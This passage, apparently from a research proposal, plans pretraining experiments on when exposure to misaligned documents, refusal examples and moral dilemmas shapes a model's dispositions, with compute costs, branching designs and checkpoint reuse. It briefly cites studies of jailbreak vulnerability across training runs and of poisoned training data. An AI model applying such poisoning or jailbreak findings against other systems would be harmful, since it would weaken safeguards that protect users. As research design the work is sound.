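| 36 separate runs | 25,500 | 225,000 |
| The same arms, branched from shared runs | 17,000 | 150,000 |
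| Early finishes | 1,700 | 15,000 |

The 36 smaller runs would cost $25,500 for each dollar in the hourly price of an H100, and the larger ones would cost $225,000. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the branched version with early finishes would cost about $37,000 at the smaller size and $330,000 at the larger. These estimates exclude post-training, testing and writing the documents.

Utilisation of 40% may be slightly optimistic. By the same formula, each run by Sam and colleagues should have taken about 4,250 hours, but it took about 5,000. Training small models often uses processors even less efficiently. Elgaar and Amiri needed 2,730 hours on the older A100 to train a model with 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens, about 1.7 times what the formula gives at 40% of that processor's peak.

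A well-funded academic group could run even the larger version. The *DataDecide* models took about 820,000 H100-hours in total, five times what the larger design needs with branching. Models of 7 billion weights would be much harder to fund. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each run at that size took about 15,000 A100-hours, so 36 runs would take 540,000 A100-hours.

### Branching from a shared run

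As in the designs for misaligned documents and refusals, each exposed model can branch from a shared control when its window opens, with one control per seed and schedule. The five branches take 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of a full run, which adds up to three runs. With the control, that makes four runs instead of six. Over the whole design, branching saves 12 runs, enough to add a fourth seed under both schedules and leave four runs for follow-ups.

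The drawback is that arms branched from the same control are not independent. Suppose the training error of one control spikes after 30 billion tokens. Any resulting damage would carry over to the branches at 40, 60 and 80 billion tokens, but not to those at 0 and 20 billion. A comparison of early and late windows would then include the effect of the spike. With three controls per schedule, one such spike could produce an apparent timing effect.

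The correlation also has an advantage: a late branch and its control share most of their training, so much of the variation between runs should cancel when the experimenter subtracts one result from the other. Chang and colleagues measured how similar pairs of models were in which jailbreaks worked on them. The correlation was 0.984 for models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their post-training seed, and 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same text.

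Only shared training makes a model a close match for its control; giving two separately trained models the same seed does not. The researchers pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with identical initial weights and the text in the same order. Small differences in the processors' arithmetic still made the runs diverge, and the correlation was 0.844, barely above that of models with different seeds.

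Early branches share less with the control than late ones, so their comparisons are noisier. If a late branch shared all noise with the control except that from post-training, the standard deviation would be roughly 2.1 points, compared with 3.44 for a branch from token zero. A small effect in a late window could then be significant while a larger one in an early window was not. The analysis should treat each control and its branches as one unit, calculate the early–late difference within it, and test whether that difference recurs across seeds.

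### Several experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) suggest another way to share a training run. While training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, they ran ten experiments at once on topics such as memorisation, poisoned data and mathematical reasoning. Together the experiments changed only 1.8% of the training text. The model scored 55.15% on benchmark questions that the experiments did not target, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without them. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and obtained the same results.

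This works only if the experiments don't affect one another. To check in advance, Bordt and Pawelczyk take a partly trained checkpoint and train it briefly with about 1% of the text replaced by data for one experiment. They measure the outcomes of all ten experiments, then repeat the procedure with the data for each of the others. They found no interactions between their own experiments. Using the same check, they detected known links between benchmarks. For example, training on the answers to an easy science test raised scores on a harder one by 6.2 points.

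Five windows for the same disposition can't share a run, because a test at the end couldn't show which window caused the effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk also advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours, so refusals and honesty probably need separate runs. Unrelated habits are better candidates for sharing a run, and a timing experiment needs them anyway for comparison.

For example, an experimenter could choose five harmless habits, such as ending answers with a summary or writing dates in an unusual format. The experimenter would teach one habit in each window of a run, rotating the habits so that over five runs every habit appears once in every window.

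| Window opens at | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 billion | A | B | C | D | E |
| 20 billion | B | C | D | E | A |
| 40 billion | C | D | E | A | B |
| 60 billion | D | E | A | B | C |
| 80 billion | E | A | B | C | D |

Five runs would cover all 25 combinations of habit and window. At 500 million tokens per habit, the habits would make up 2.5% of the text. That is slightly more than in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, so the check for interactions would be essential.

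Another of their methods could measure how much more value-laden text a later window needs. Every 1,000 steps, a program tested the model's knowledge of certain invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared in the upcoming text, so that the model's knowledge followed a planned course. The final measure of that knowledge was 0.05, against a target of 0.08. A timing experiment could use such a program to bring the disposition to the same strength in every window, then compare the number of tokens each window took. The persistence test would also be fairer if the models started it with equally strong dispositions.

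### Using released checkpoints

Using released checkpoints avoids the need to train the shared runs. The suite by van der Wal and colleagues has 154 checkpoints for each of its 50 runs, and includes the training text in the order each seed used. A branch from one of the largest models, with a window of 10 billion tokens and a horizon of 10 billion, would take about 34 H100-hours by the formula. Five onsets with ten seeds each, and a matching control for every branch, would take about 3,400 H100-hours, a fifth of the compute for the branched design at 1.7 billion weights. Ten seeds also reduce the smallest detectable gap between two arms to 2.5 points if the standard deviation is 2, or 4.3 if it is 3.44.

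The learning rate fell throughout these runs, so the experimenter would have to raise it to the same level for every exposure, which has the same drawbacks as any other reset. The models are also small. Even the largest, with 410 million weights, did no better than chance on several reasoning tests, so moral dilemmas are probably beyond them. Refusals may be easier to study at this size. Chang and colleagues post-trained models with 150 and 300 million weights and found that each pretraining run had its own stable pattern of vulnerability to jailbreaks, as was also the case for models with 1 billion weights.

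The *DataDecide* models are larger, at up to 1 billion weights, and also come with intermediate checkpoints. At the largest size, all three seeds ran to completion, and existing runs on any of the 25 text collections could serve as the unexposed runs for a falling schedule. An experimenter would still need new controls with neutral documents in the windows, but could branch these from the released checkpoints too.

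### Why a null result in small models may mislead

Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models predict which text is best for larger ones. They ranked 25 collections of text by the scores of models with 150 million weights. The ranking correctly predicted which of two collections would be better at 1 billion weights in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and used roughly 2% of the computation. If timing effects were equally predictable, a small-scale sweep would put about eight of the ten pairs of windows in the right order.

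That assumption is doubtful, because the 80% applies to tests of general ability, and results on some of those were hard to predict from small models of any size. Some effects also appear only once models reach a certain level. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, extra reasoning problems in pretraining improved reasoning only in models with at least 546 million weights, and the effects of other interventions generally grew with model size. The advantage of early reflections on the dilemmas grew with scale too, so a null result from small models is no reason to cancel the larger experiment.

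Positive results in small models can also mislead. Elgaar and Amiri found that the order of the text affected the stability of training in models with up to 160 million weights, but the differences were smaller at 410 million. They suggest that small models are more sensitive to order because their capacity is limited. An early advantage in a small model could also result from limited capacity and disappear in a larger model.

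Small models are more useful for preparing the main experiment than for predicting its result. They can show whether the neutral and value-laden documents are equally easy to learn, whether the experiments in a shared run interact, and how much refusals vary between seeds. The full design at 1.7 billion weights is worth running once a positive control of that size clearly differs from the unexposed model on both dispositions. If it differs only on refusals, the experimenter can study refusals at that size and test the dilemmas only in the larger version.
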